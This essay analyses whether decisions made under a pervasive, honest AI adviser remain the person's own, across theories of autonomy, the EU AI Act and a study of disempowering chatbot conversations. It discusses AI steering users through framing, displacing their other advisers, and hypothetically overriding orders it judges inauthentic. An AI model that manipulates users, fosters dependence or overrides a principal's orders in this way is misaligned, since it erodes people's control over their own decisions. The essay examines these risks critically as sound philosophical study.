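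Pugh takes this approach, arguing that an influence undermines a person's autonomy if it leads her to hold irrational beliefs or leaves her without true beliefs that she needs for her decision. It also does if it gives her a motive without engaging her judgment, and she either doesn't endorse the motive or endorses it in a way that doesn't fit the rest of her character. Nobody has to intend any of this. Pugh even counts an unintentional omission as deception if it leaves someone without a belief she needs. By this standard, Mara's adviser might have undermined her autonomy by not mentioning her predecessor's unwritten promise to the valley, even though it couldn't have known about the promise. Few people would call this deception, but it leaves Mara as uninformed as deliberate concealment would.

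Pugh thinks that arguing with someone about her values doesn't undermine her autonomy. On some models of medical practice, doctors should answer questions objectively and avoid influencing the patient's choice. Pugh replies that a doctor may challenge the priorities of a patient who wants to refuse a life-saving injection because it will hurt a little. In Pugh's view, making her think about her reasons helps her decide for herself, even if she still refuses. So the adviser could reasonably argue that lives elsewhere matter more than the valley's access to a ward, as long as the aim was to make Mara think about this and not just to make her give in.

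Beth is a philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed to value work as her colleague Ann does. Her new values fit together, and she endorses acting on them. Pugh accepts the surprising result that, on his view, she is now autonomous, as Ann is. He imagines that Beth will be paralysed unless she has an operation that would lower her IQ by about five points. Before the brainwashing she might have agreed to it, but now she refuses because philosophy is all she cares about. Pugh thinks this refusal can clearly be autonomous. He suggests that the brainwashing instead affects whether we can hold her accountable for what she does.

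Pugh also thinks historical conditions give the wrong result in some ordinary cases of persuasion. In his example, Alex detests Ben, but Ben's well-researched speech changes Alex's mind about a policy. Alex feels alienated from his new opinion just because it came from Ben. Pugh says that Christman would have to deny that the opinion is Alex's own. This seems unfair to Christman, whose test for alienation requires much more than annoyance at an opinion's source.

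The operation example shows that Beth's doctors shouldn't operate against her will. But people keep the right to refuse treatment even when they are running their lives badly, so the example doesn't show that Beth governs herself as fully as Ann does. Pugh limits his claim to the kind of autonomy that matters in bioethics.

Pugh's view takes some account of the past. He thinks that someone who has never evaluated a central part of her outlook, even implicitly, isn't autonomous with respect to it. Mara weighed each of the twelve arguments that raised her limit on extra driving from twelve minutes to sixty. Pugh would want to know whether she ever considered the sixty-minute limit itself.

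### What pervasive influence adds

Most of this would apply equally to an honest friend whom Mara consulted once. But her adviser's influence is pervasive, affecting most of her decisions and the values by which she judges the adviser. In *Situating Vulnerability*, a proposal for governing AI systems that present themselves as caring, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways such a system can threaten a person's authorship of her decisions. In stealth influence, it steers her through framing, order and warmth, so that she doesn't notice the pressure. In substitution, it gradually takes over things she used to do for herself, and she stops working out her own reasons, putting up with indecision, and consulting people who might disagree.

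Mara's adviser can avoid stealth influence by being open about how it presents things. Openness doesn't prevent substitution, which can happen openly. Xu and colleagues blame substitution partly on addictive design, but a tool might replace a person's own efforts just by being useful for long enough.

They also argue that a user's consent isn't evidence of autonomy, since someone who has handed over her judgment may be entirely satisfied. This is too strong, because people often notice and resent it when someone else is running their lives. Mara's satisfaction is therefore some evidence that nobody is running hers, though that evidence weakens as the adviser comes to influence what satisfies her.

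The adviser could gain this kind of influence in three ways, one of which is by choosing which options Mara considers. For the maternity ward, it compared closure, temporary staff and a merger with the next hospital. It left out a small unit run by midwives, because such units hardly appeared in the studies it relied on. Jon Elster illustrates adaptive preferences, which change to fit what is available, with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster thinks such a change isn't autonomous when it happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate effort to want less. After three years of similar lists, Mara may no longer want the kinds of solution that never appear on them. Unlike the fox, she may not know what she is missing, but she can ask what else is possible.

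The adviser may also supply the standards by which Mara judges it. Suppose she looks back at forty disagreements with the adviser. It was right in thirty-two of them by her present standards, but in only twenty-two by the standards she held three years ago, when she gave more weight to long journeys. The adviser's arguments changed her standards, and that change accounts for the other ten successes. Her new standards may well be better. But a persuasive adviser will tend to look more reliable over time even if its recommendations don't improve, so its record is weaker evidence than it seems.

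The third route is that the AI displaces other advisers. Before closing anything, Mara used to phone the head midwife and an old union official. They took days to reply and were wrong more often than the AI, so she gradually called them less. They stopped following the network's affairs closely, and on the few occasions she still asked, their advice was worse. This gave her another reason not to ask, though nobody had tried to push them out.

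Each family of theories can detect some of this influence, but through different conditions.

| | Endorsement | Reasons-responsiveness | Historical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser selects the options | Only if Mara rejects her choice or feels estranged from it | Receptivity: she can't respond to reasons for an option she never considers | Her reflection must be free of distortion; unnoticed adaptation may also bypass her judgment |
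| The adviser supplies the standards | Only if the new standards conflict with values she still holds | Receptivity to the reasons there are, including those that her new standards leave out | Her reflection must be free of distortion, but she reflects using the new standards |
| The adviser displaces its rivals | Only if she regrets losing them | Receptivity: she may miss what the adviser misses, and not notice if it becomes unreliable | She must be able to reflect under a variety of conditions |

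The first column isn't necessarily a problem for an endorsement theorist. If Mara is content with the options, the standards and the lack of other advisers, he can say that her working life has become narrower but is still her own. This position is consistent, but he couldn't object until she became unhappy.

Mara judged the adviser's arguments for herself, so a critic has little to object to in the origin of her values. Most of the historical conditions in the table therefore concern how she reflects. Christman's requirement that people reflect under varied conditions is the most useful here. If Mara thinks about her priorities only in conversation with the adviser, we don't know how she would regard them after a week with the head midwife.

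Reasons-responsiveness theorists can detect all three routes, but only when Mara becomes less sensitive to reasons. If the adviser is better than the people it displaced, Mara and the adviser together may respond to more reasons once those people are gone. A theorist who counts the adviser as part of Mara's way of deciding would have to call the change an improvement.

### Objections to the dependence itself

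Relational theorists would start from Mara's dependence, whether or not it makes her decisions worse. They hold that autonomy depends on a person's relations with others. The mildest version of this view is that people need support from others to develop the abilities that self-government requires. Pugh accepts this, and it is compatible with all three families of accounts. Marina Oshana, Natalie Stoljar and Paul Benson go further. Each thinks that someone can endorse her way of life on reflection and still lack autonomy.

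Oshana holds that an autonomous person must have real control over her life in relation to other people. If she lives at someone else's discretion, she lacks that control, even if they treat her kindly and she likes the arrangement. Mara can dismiss her adviser today, and it has no power to punish her. But a company runs the adviser and could change it or raise its price. If the hospitals could no longer manage without it, Mara would be working partly at the company's discretion. In the base case she could still run the network alone, though more slowly, so Oshana's objection has limited force for now.

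Stoljar is concerned with the content of the norms that people absorb. If a woman wants cosmetic surgery only because a sexist society has taught her that her worth depends on her looks, a theorist like Stoljar can deny that the desire is autonomous, however carefully the woman has reflected on it. This reasoning is harder to apply to Mara, because her adviser hasn't taught her that she is worth less than anyone else.

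Benson's work fits Mara's case better. He describes a nineteenth-century doctor who believes, based on the medical opinion of his day, that his excitable wife is mentally ill. She trusts him and loses her sense that she is competent to answer for what she does. He doesn't mean to harm or trick her, but Benson thinks she is less free than before. Mara's adviser is more accurate than this doctor, and it has never told her that her judgment is unsound. But if Mara has lost the same confidence because the adviser has won so many of their arguments, Benson could say that reading its reasons doesn't restore that confidence.

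The usual reply is that objecting to dependence itself rules out freely chosen lives of deference. A monk who has sworn obedience has given up much of the control that Oshana requires for autonomy. Pugh worries that such views could justify interfering with people in the name of their own autonomy. He suspects that at least some of these theorists have in mind an ideal of independence and equal standing, which is different from living by one's own values.

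Oshana could answer that a monk's life may be admirable without being autonomous, and that nobody may force him to leave the monastery. This avoids the worst consequences, but it also means that Mara's lack of autonomy in this sense wouldn't show that her order was someone else's. The monk is less of a problem for Benson, because he can obey his abbot and still feel entitled to explain and defend his life. Mara could also defer on nearly everything and keep that confidence, so a critic who follows Benson would need evidence of how she sees herself, beyond the number of times she took the advice.

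### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law deals with manipulation, but not with dependence as such. Article 5 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. The European Commission's original proposal covered subliminal techniques likely to cause physical or psychological harm to the person influenced or to someone else. The adopted text also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and refers to significant harm without limiting it to physical or psychological harm.

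The ban on manipulation applies only if the system uses one of these techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She must also make a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

Mara's case might meet some of these conditions. She probably wouldn't have closed the ward without three years of advice, and a woman in the valley could come to serious harm on the way to hospital. But the adviser used no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also gave Mara more information than she would otherwise have had, so it would be hard to argue that it impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to intend the distortion, but the system must still have used a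 prohibited technique.

Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in a significantly harmful way. This ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation. A hospital director who trusts her adviser too much would hardly qualify. Honest but pervasive influence therefore falls outside Article 5, even if the person influenced has stopped consulting anyone else.

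## Cases in which the accounts disagree

A lawyer could clear Mara's adviser under Article 5 without knowing much about Mara, but a philosopher would need to know more about her, and theories differ on which facts matter. Four variants of her case illustrate this. In each, the adviser is honest, manipulates nobody and recommends closing the ward, and Mara orders the closure. The variants differ in how she decides to give the order and how she became someone who would give it.

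### Mara gladly defers

Suppose Mara ran hospitals for fifteen years before she had an AI adviser. She reviewed her record and concluded that a good adviser would make these decisions better than she did. Because she cared more about patients than about making the choices herself, she resolved to follow whatever the adviser recommended. When the file on the ward arrives, she skims it and signs cheerfully. She would have signed just as cheerfully if the adviser had recommended keeping the ward open.

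Frankfurt would count the order as Mara's, since she wants the recommendation to move her and has no reservations about it. Watson's answer would depend on where the ranking of outcomes came from. He compares deliberation to a calculation in decision theory, in which a person gives each possible outcome a value, weights the values by probability and takes the action with the highest total. He contrasts a view drawn from Hume, in which reason only calculates the totals, with one drawn from Plato, which he prefers, in which reason also sets the values. An adviser could therefore supply every probability and leave Mara's standpoint intact, as long as the values were hers.

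Suppose she would accept twelve minutes of extra driving in the valley for each life a closure saves elsewhere in a year. Closing the maternity ward adds an hour, so by her values it must save at least five lives a year. If the adviser knows this and forecasts that closure will save six, the closure order follows from her values, although she never did the calculation. If it forecasts two and recommends closure because it gives long journeys less weight than she does, its ranking has replaced hers. The file explains the recommendation, but she only skimmed it.

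Mara's own weighing fails badly on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because she would have signed either way. A blog post about the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, *Disambiguating 'Autonomy'* (2009), and the discussion beneath it suggest a partial defence. The post describes a follower who isn't blind, because he follows his leader because of the leader's reliability. Mara chose her adviser for that reason. If she still watches its record, she responds to reasons for and against trusting it, though not to reasons for and against closing the ward.

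The same discussion bears on how much it matters that Mara would have followed the opposite advice. The author gave Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her values replaced, as an example of someone who still responds to reasons. One reader objected that Beth would have become a glamour model just as readily if the neuroscientists had wired her that way. The author replied that we should hold Beth's actual character fixed and vary only the reasons she faces. Anyone who counts the adviser as part of Mara's way of deciding can likewise say that reversing its advice changes her way of deciding rather than the reasons she faces, so the joint process still passes the test.

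Historical theorists can most easily count this Mara as autonomous. She used her own judgment to adopt the arrangement, for reasons she had held for years. Nothing bypassed her capacities, so Mele has no ground for disqualifying her wish to defer. Christman would ask whether she would feel alienated from the arrangement if she reflected on how it began, and she would not.

### Mara drifts towards cost

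Now suppose that Mara reads every recommendation closely and sends back the bad ones. When she started, she thought a hospital network existed to put care within people's reach. Three years later, she thinks first about what a service costs and what else the money would buy. The adviser never argued for this change, and Mara hasn't noticed it. Her questions were mostly about budgets, so the adviser's true answers were too, and she got used to thinking in those terms.

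Frankfurt's verdict is the same as before, because Mara endorses the order and, on his account, it doesn't matter where her attitudes came from. Watson's condition is slightly stricter. He observes that some desires influence a person's judgment only while she has them. Before and afterwards she would judge differently, and when calm she would regret the influence. If Mara puts cost first only at her desk, and would put access first again by the second week of her summer leave, then cost isn't really one of her values. If she would still put cost first while on leave, Watson would count the order as hers.

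Her own weighing passes Fischer and Ravizza's test because she would notice if snow closed the road or the ambulance crew resigned, and the test requires only an understandable pattern of such responses. It would fail if the drift had gone so far that no fact about travel could count as a reason for her any more.

Christman and Mele disagree about this variant, although most people group their accounts together. Suppose Mara's deputy shows her the old files, and Mara feels and judges that this priority has no place in any story of her life that she could accept. On Christman's later conditions, the priority isn't her own, even if she could quickly give it up. Mele disqualifies a value only if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her judgment and she can't give it up. Getting used to budgets probably did bypass Mara's judgment, since nobody gave her a reason to rank cost first. But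 she could go back to her old priorities once someone pointed out the change, so the second requirement isn't met and Mele's condition doesn't count against the order.

Christman and Mele can also disagree in the opposite direction. If Mara heard the whole history and was content with it, but could no longer think in any other terms, Christman would accept the priority and Mele might not, though he would if her older concern for patients gave her grounds to identify with it. Christman considers what she would say about her past, while Mele considers how she acquired the value and whether she could now change it.

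Of the two, Mele seems too generous when Mara would reject the priority but has never noticed it. Her ability to drop it helps her little while it governs every order she signs. But Mele can describe her situation more exactly because, as Weimer reports, he distinguishes a person's autonomy in developing an attitude from her autonomy in continuing to hold it and in letting it influence what she does. Mara had little control over how her priority developed. She could control whether she keeps it if somebody prompted her to examine it. She has a good deal of control over its influence, since she reads each file and acts on a considered judgment.

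### Mara does not recognise herself

In this variant, Mara's priorities haven't shifted. She reads the case for closing the ward, finds no fault in it, and signs the order. But signing it seems to her like something another director would do, and she still feels this way after thinking about it for longer.

Watson would say that the order is Mara's, because she judged that closure was the thing to do and that judgment moved her. He can also account for her discomfort. He compares a celibate, who sees value in sex but more in abstinence, with a man who believes his sexual desires are the devil's work. Only the celibate gives up something he values. If Mara still values the valley's access, she feels the loss of something she had reason to protect. If she no longer sees any case for keeping small wards and winces only because her mother was a country midwife, her discomfort doesn't reflect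 her values. Either way, she acts from her own standpoint. The exception would be a much deeper split, since Watson is inclined to think that in severe cases a person with more than one standpoint really has none.

For Frankfurt, the answer depends on which motive she wants to be moved by. If she wishes that her pity for the valley had moved her instead, she resembles his unwilling addict, with a sound argument in place of the craving. If she is resigned to being moved by arguments, his later work makes the order hers. The hardest case is the one in which she wants the argument to move her but still can't see the result as her own. She meets his 1971 condition, but his later remarks, about what a person cannot bring herself to will, suggest that the order goes against what she cares about most.

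Part of the trouble is that "identify" can mean either acknowledging something as part of oneself or approving of it, as Christman points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People often acknowledge traits they don't approve of, such as a short temper. Mara has the rarer problem of approving of her order without being able to acknowledge it as hers.

Mara could also be wrong about what she cares about. According to *Disambiguating 'Autonomy'*, Arpaly distinguishes authenticity, or acting on one's deep concerns, from self-identification, or acting on what one takes those concerns to be. Mara may have cared less about small places than she liked to believe, in which case the order reflects her deep concerns more than she realises. Her husband may be a better judge of this than she is.

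The other theorists have less to say about her feeling of estrangement. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether a bad argument would also have convinced her. They wouldn't say she lacked ownership because of one uncomfortable decision. Mele would find no bypassing. Christman is the most concerned with alienation, but his conditions apply to a person's basic values and commitments, and she may feel alienated only from this one order. If she also can't accept the priority behind the order, then on his view that priority isn't her own.

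### Mara grew up with the adviser

Suppose instead that Mara's parents gave her the adviser when she was four. It taught her to reflect by listing the reasons on both sides, asking who would disagree and why, and waiting until a bad mood had passed. It was always honest with her, and she still consults it at fifty.

Frankfurt sees no incoherence in saying that someone else is responsible, even morally responsible, for a person's having free will. So he can credit the adviser for Mara's ability to form second-order volitions and still regard those volitions as hers. Watson excludes attitudes that rest on upbringing alone, but not values that a person learned as a child and would now defend. He therefore has no objection to Mara's values if she would defend them.

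Mara's own weighing is harder to separate from the joint process here. If she switched the adviser off for a month, she would still weigh things the way it taught her. Whether her weighing passes Fischer and Ravizza's test depends on how well the adviser taught her.

If historical theorists set a condition strict enough to exclude this upbringing, it may exclude everyone else's too. Suzy Killmister rejects the usual ban on bypassing for this reason, as Mitchell-Yellin explains in a review of her *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*. She thinks it would rule out much of early education, including lessons that develop the capacities a person needs to be autonomous. Mele, who credits even small children with some control over their values, would need to know whether the adviser used Mara's judgment or bypassed it. The adviser would be using her judgment if it showed her, at six, what happened when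 she answered in a temper.

To apply Christman's account, we need to know whether the teaching distorted Mara's reflection, and she may not be able to tell us. Buss and Westlund note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that on theories like his, a person can be mistaken about whether she is really reasoning. Suppose the adviser taught Mara, in good faith, to stop deliberating once she felt calm. It would seem to her that she was reflecting. If her deputy asked her to think about her childhood with the adviser, she would think until she felt calm and then say she was content with it.

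Someone whose grandmother taught her to sleep on every decision could be in a similar position, but she would have met teachers, friends and in-laws who decided things differently, and she wouldn't have kept asking her grandmother about every lease and surgeon. It matters a good deal whether Mara had other people to learn from.

### The verdicts

In the table, "depends" marks a verdict that turns on a fact the variant leaves open.

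| | Frankfurt | Watson | Fischer and Ravizza: her weighing alone | Fischer and Ravizza: the joint process | Christman | Mele |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladly defers | Hers | Depends: did her own ranking decide it? | Not hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Drifts towards cost | Hers | Depends: does she still put cost first on holiday? | Hers | Hers | Depends: would she feel alienated if she learned the history? | Hers, as long as she could change back |
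| Does not recognise herself | Not hers, unless she is resigned to it | Hers | Depends: would a bad argument have convinced her? | Hers | Depends: does she reject the value or only this order? | Hers |
| Grew up with the adviser | Hers | Hers, if she would defend her values | Depends: what did she learn to notice? | Hers | Depends: did the teaching distort her reflection? | Depends: did the teaching use her judgment or go around it? |

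The joint process passes in every variant because the adviser is good in all of them, so we learn about the quality of the advice from that column but very little about Mara. Christman's account leaves the most verdicts undecided because it relies on reactions that Mara hasn't had yet.

### What the accounts disagree about

If a surgeon had installed the deferring Mara's faith in the adviser overnight, Frankfurt and Watson would keep their verdicts, while Christman, Mele, and Fischer and Ravizza would have reason to change theirs. These theorists disagree about whether a person's past matters in itself or only through its effects on her present psychology.

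*Disambiguating 'Autonomy'* suggests that some of the appeal of historical accounts may come from a confusion. Independence of mind clearly has to do with how someone came by her opinions, so people may assume that other things called autonomy must have a history condition too. The post is about moral responsibility, where this suggestion is more plausible than it is for a person's control over her own life.

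Mitchell-Yellin proposes a way to give the past a smaller role. Valuing something partly involves being disposed to feel glad when it does well and sorry when it does badly, and someone may have that disposition only if it has shown itself over time. If so, nobody can start valuing a thing overnight. The Mara with the surgically installed faith has a strong urge to obey her adviser but doesn't yet value obeying it. This explains much of what seems wrong with the surgery without casting doubt on values formed in childhood. It doesn't address the worry about drift, though, because after three years of caring about budgets Mara certainly values low costs.

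In the next case, her past is unchanged, but the figures behind the recommendation are badly wrong in a way that neither she nor the adviser could have discovered. Only the verdicts in the two Fischer and Ravizza columns could change, because the other theorists in the table don't require contact with actual reasons. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, uses Columbus to support the other theorists. He knew very little about what lay to the west, but he wasn't necessarily irrational to sail there, and Arpaly doubts that anyone would deny that the decision was an exercise of his own agency. This conflicts with Pugh's view that lacking an important true belief can undermine a person's autonomy.

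A reasons-responsiveness theorist can accept the point about Columbus if Columbus would have reconsidered when shown a better map. The dispute then narrows to people who couldn't have taken in better information when it came. Mara is in the same position as Columbus if she would have caught her mistake about the figures when shown the true records, and in a worse one if she never reads the records.

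The remaining disagreement is over whose process we are judging. This is why Fischer and Ravizza have two columns, but it affects other theories too. Watson needs to know whether the ranking behind the order was Mara's or the adviser's. Christman relies on Mara's reflection, and if she grew up with the adviser, much of her method of reflecting came from it. Choosing a different theory therefore doesn't remove the need to decide which parts of the process are Mara's and which are the adviser's, although Frankfurt's comes close, since it needs only her attitude to her own motives.

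### Requiring every account, or any one of them

Each theory accounts for something that the others leave out, so we could combine them and say that a decision is someone's own only if she endorses it, it responds to reasons and she acquired her values acceptably. A theory by the philosopher Laura Ekstrom, which Arpaly quotes, partly does this. On Ekstrom's view, a person acts autonomously only if she has critically evaluated her motive in light of her conception of the good, nobody coerced her into it, and it fits with her other attitudes. Arpaly remarks that autonomy would then be a bit like fitness, a sensible aim but not people's normal condition. She adds that if we also used the theory to decide who is responsible, we would probably have to excuse the divided hero of *Crime and Punishment* for his murder.

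Ordinary patients, like Dostoevsky's murderer, would fail the combined conditions. Suppose a woman agrees to a knee operation on her surgeon's advice. She is frightened and half wants to run away, she couldn't tell a good choice of implant from a bad one, and she trusts doctors because her mother did and has never thought about why. On a strict reading, she would fail all three conditions, yet any acceptable theory of basic autonomy has to count her consent as hers.

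The opposite policy is to accept a decision as the person's own if it satisfies any one account. Every variant of Mara's case then passes, since each row of the table contains at least one "hers". Many other decisions also pass. Kit does whatever Claude recommends about college and girlfriends, and his decisions pass because he likes living that way. Beth's pass on the evening after the brainwashing. If joint processes count, a marionette with a wise puppeteer also passes.

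Suppose that ordinary decisions made on advice satisfy each of the three families of account 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Then 51 per cent of them satisfy all three, and 99 per cent satisfy at least one. In reality the families overlap, which makes the gap smaller, but requiring all three would still rule out many ordinary decisions, and requiring only one would allow almost anything. If we required two of the three, the unwilling addict might pass by satisfying the historical and reasons-responsiveness accounts, even though he hates what he does, and nobody could explain why those two accounts should outweigh his lack of endorsement.

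### Several dimensions of autonomy

Some philosophers would rate each condition of autonomy separately. Catriona Mackenzie groups seven conditions along three axes, which *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie's relational theory of autonomy* lists as self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization. Roughly, self-determination concerns a person's freedom and opportunities to choose, self-governance concerns her ability to make choices that express who she is, and self-authorization concerns her view of herself as entitled to direct her life and answer for it. A person's level of autonomy also has to be assessed in context.

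Mara's freedom and opportunities are the same in all four variants, and most of the disagreement in the table concerns self-governance. The table doesn't cover self-authorization, which includes Mara's confidence in answering for her decisions. The Mara who gladly defers might explain to a public meeting, with complete confidence, why she runs her hospitals this way. The Mara who drifted might be equally confident but mistakenly believe that she still puts access first. The Mara who doesn't recognise herself might lack the confidence to explain her decisions and send her deputy instead.

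In *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, Killmister (2018) distinguishes four dimensions of autonomy, united by the idea of self-governance. Self-definition concerns how well a person's values, beliefs and goals fit together. Self-realisation concerns whether her intentions follow from her deliberation, and her actions from her intentions. Self-unification concerns whether her intentions and actions uphold her values, beliefs and goals. Killmister calls these three dimensions local and the fourth, self-constitution, global. Self-constitution concerns how far a person takes on commitments at all.

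According to Mitchell-Yellin, this implies that the "contented slave" and the "deferential wife", two standard examples of people who willingly serve someone else, have a great deal of local autonomy but too little global autonomy. They are also in a double bind, because they can increase one only by reducing the other. The Mara who gladly defers may be in the same bind at work. If she began forming her own opinions about wards again, she would soon disagree with orders she had resolved to give. At first she would feel more divided, and she would score lower on a survey of contentment.

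Killmister also differs from Watson on the Mara who doesn't recognise herself. Watson gives her values priority over her intention, whereas Killmister gives priority to neither, so Mara could resolve a conflict between them by changing either one. She could withdraw the order, or she could come to accept that she is a director who closes wards. Mitchell-Yellin doubts that an intention could have any authority independently of the person's values.

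The Mara who drifted does well on all four of Killmister's dimensions. Her values fit together, she acts on them, and she has plenty of commitments. Killmister's account doesn't take the change into account because it rejects a historical condition. Killmister accepts a similar result for thoroughly manipulated people, and argues that rival accounts can't avoid it either.

Separate scores describe Mara better than a single verdict would, and she can use them to see what to work on. But anyone who has to act on them needs to know how much a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another, and that surely depends on what they are about to do. A family deciding whom to blame for the closure will care about different scores than a doctor deciding whether Mara may refuse an operation.

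### Different concepts for different purposes

This is close to Arpaly's view. The post *Disambiguating 'Autonomy'* lists eight things that she thinks people mean by the word. They are authenticity, self-identification, self-control, being able to look after oneself, independence of mind, the moral right that a thief or an assailant violates, "heroic" autonomy, and responsiveness to reasons. The post's author finds the "heroic" kind unclear, and wonders whether we should drop the word "autonomy" and name whichever of these we mean.

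One reader replied that nearly all of the post's eight kinds of autonomy reduce to responding to reasons or to political liberty. The author answered that a person can have any one of the eight without any other. Wolverine, the comic-book hero, gained new powers from surgery that violated his rights. Huckleberry Finn lacks self-control, because he can't make himself turn in a runaway slave although he believes he should, but his compassion responds to good reasons. These examples are convincing, and they show that some familiar inferences are unreliable. For example, even if Mara is to blame for the closure, it doesn't follow that she has the kind of autonomy that others must not interfere with.

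#### Blame

Arpaly warns against assuming that we can use a theory of autonomy to decide whom to blame. Fischer and Ravizza's theory can be used this way, because they take autonomous actions to be more or less the ones for which people are responsible. Frankfurt wasn't trying to identify those actions. Arpaly discusses David Velleman's example in which he meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, loses his temper and ends the friendship. Afterwards he realises that grievances stored up over weeks had already determined the outcome, and that it was "my resentment speaking, not I". By common sense, he is still to blame. Velleman agrees, but says he is to blame for failing to keep watch on his resentment.

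Arpaly thinks this explanation needs more support than a footnote. We sometimes blame a person who had no warning and no means of stopping herself. A duty to keep watch also couldn't explain praise. Suppose the friend had been behaving worse and worse, and breaking with him was the right thing to do. We might well say "good for you".

The Mara who doesn't recognise herself therefore can't escape blame by telling a bereaved family that the argument was responsible for the order and she wasn't. The Mara who gladly defers is harder to judge. We might blame her only for setting up the arrangement, but she did that carefully and on good evidence. If the closure saves six lives, she deserves some credit for choosing a good adviser, but we can hardly give her much for the closure itself, which she would have cancelled on request. Arpaly regards responsiveness to reasons as the only sense of autonomy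 that moral responsibility strictly requires. That makes the two columns for Fischer and Ravizza the relevant ones, but we still have to choose between them.

#### Protection from paternalism

The standard for competence to decide about treatment is much lower and has little to do with the theories in the table. Arpaly takes four abilities from a clinical guide to psychiatric assessment. A patient is competent if she can understand the relevant facts, appreciate how they bear on her own situation, use them rationally to reach a choice, and communicate that choice. The guide doesn't mention wholeheartedness, alienation or levels of desire. Unwilling addicts and people torn by inner conflict often have all four abilities, and doctors then have to let them refuse treatment.

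Mara has these abilities in every variant, including the one in which she doesn't bother to use them. Relying too much on an AI system wouldn't entitle anyone to take over her medical decisions or her bank account. But this protects her only in her own affairs. If the hospital board cancelled the closure, it would be acting for the sake of women in the valley, and overruling a director for other people's sake isn't paternalism.

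#### Authority over an obedient AI

One reason Mara's instruction to an obedient AI system to carry out the closure can have authority is that she holds the office. It would be unwise to require more for this authority than that she is competent and genuinely gave the order. If the system could set aside orders it judged not sufficiently her own, it would be deciding which of her decisions counted, and the Mara who gladly defers would lose the one power she has kept.

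The other reason is that her approval acts as a check on the system. Suppose one recommendation in ten is bad, and Mara would reject eight out of ten bad ones. Of every hundred recommendations, she would then turn two bad ones into orders. If she approved everything, she would turn ten bad ones into orders, and her approval would not reduce the danger at all. This difference remains even if she endorses both ways of working equally and came to them by equally good routes.

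For this purpose, we have to judge Mara's weighing alone, because the joint process includes the adviser she is supposed to check. The Mara who drifted can check the adviser's reasoning well, but she is a poor check on its lopsided concern with cost because she now shares it. If she grew up with the adviser, she may catch fewer of its mistakes than she expects. She learned from it where to look, so she will tend to overlook what it overlooks, such as a promise that nobody wrote down.

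#### Mara's own question

Frankfurt's account is of little use for any of these purposes. He and Velleman disagree about which actions are autonomous, but Arpaly asks what exactly they are disagreeing about if neither is trying to settle who is to blame or whom doctors may overrule. She doubts that "this isn't really me" always expresses the same thought. Similarly, people who own houses say "I don't really have a home" because they travel too much, dislike the people they live with, or miss another city.

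Arpaly suggests that some theories of autonomy may really be about peace of mind or a good life. If so, Frankfurt's account would be useful even in the variant where he and Watson disagree. On Watson's account, Mara acted on her own judgment, and the valley can hold her to it. But she still has to decide whether to spend another ten years giving orders in which she can't recognise herself, and she shouldn't ignore her estrangement as evidence in that decision.

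## What studies of AI advice show, and which account each result bears on

Some evidence about real advice-seekers comes from people who go back and tell an AI that they feel estranged from something they did on its advice. Other evidence comes from experiments that gave people bad advice or measured their values before and after a conversation. All of these cases involve far less contact than Mara's three years with her adviser.

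### Regret and approval in real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025 to find out how often such conversations disempower people. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with those values.

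In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The AI might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. She might know the facts but give in to unnoticed pressure to put economic needs first. Or she might value the forest throughout but, short of time, submit an AI-drafted comment that doesn't express her view.

This definition mixes the accounts. Accurate beliefs matter most to reasons-responsiveness theorists, but these theorists require an ability to take in the facts, and the researchers say they are concerned with outcomes, not capacities. Someone who accepts whatever the AI tells her gets no inaccurate beliefs from it as long as it tells her the truth. The condition on actions is close to Watson's view. The condition on value judgments combines two accounts. If the woman still values the forest most, a judgment against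 it fails Watson's test. If the pressure has changed her values, the judgment may pass his test, but a historical theorist would still object to the pressure.

Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. Claude models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions, the three parts of the definition. The potential was severe for beliefs if the AI confirmed a user's delusion, for value judgments if the user systematically handed over moral judgments to the AI, and for actions if the user outsourced many decisions in different areas of life.

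Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). The other two forms were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

Mara's reliance might well count as severe, since she takes hospital decisions of every kind to her adviser, even if it has served her values perfectly. The researchers accept this and draw a comparison with a doctor, whose control over a patient's treatment and over what she understands of it creates potential for harm however well the doctor behaves. But the ratings could also miss Mara's reliance, because the models rated one conversation at a time and a single question about a maternity ward doesn't reveal a habit. The low rates therefore don't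 show how many people rely on heavy counsel. They are also approximate. More than 95 per cent of the models' ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a rating of "moderate" is that close whether the human chose "mild" or "severe".

To find actual harm, the researchers looked for signs such as regret. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million, and that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent, about 720. They found no distorted value judgments. In one group of about fifty conversations, people had sent messages that the AI wrote or coached them to write, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it at once, and some said, "I should have listened to my own intuition."

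This regret bears on endorsement, but the messages often led to quarrels or rejection, so some of these people may have regretted the result more than how they reached it. A man whose AI-written apology won his girlfriend back might never have thought that the words weren't his. It would be stronger evidence if people disowned messages that had worked.

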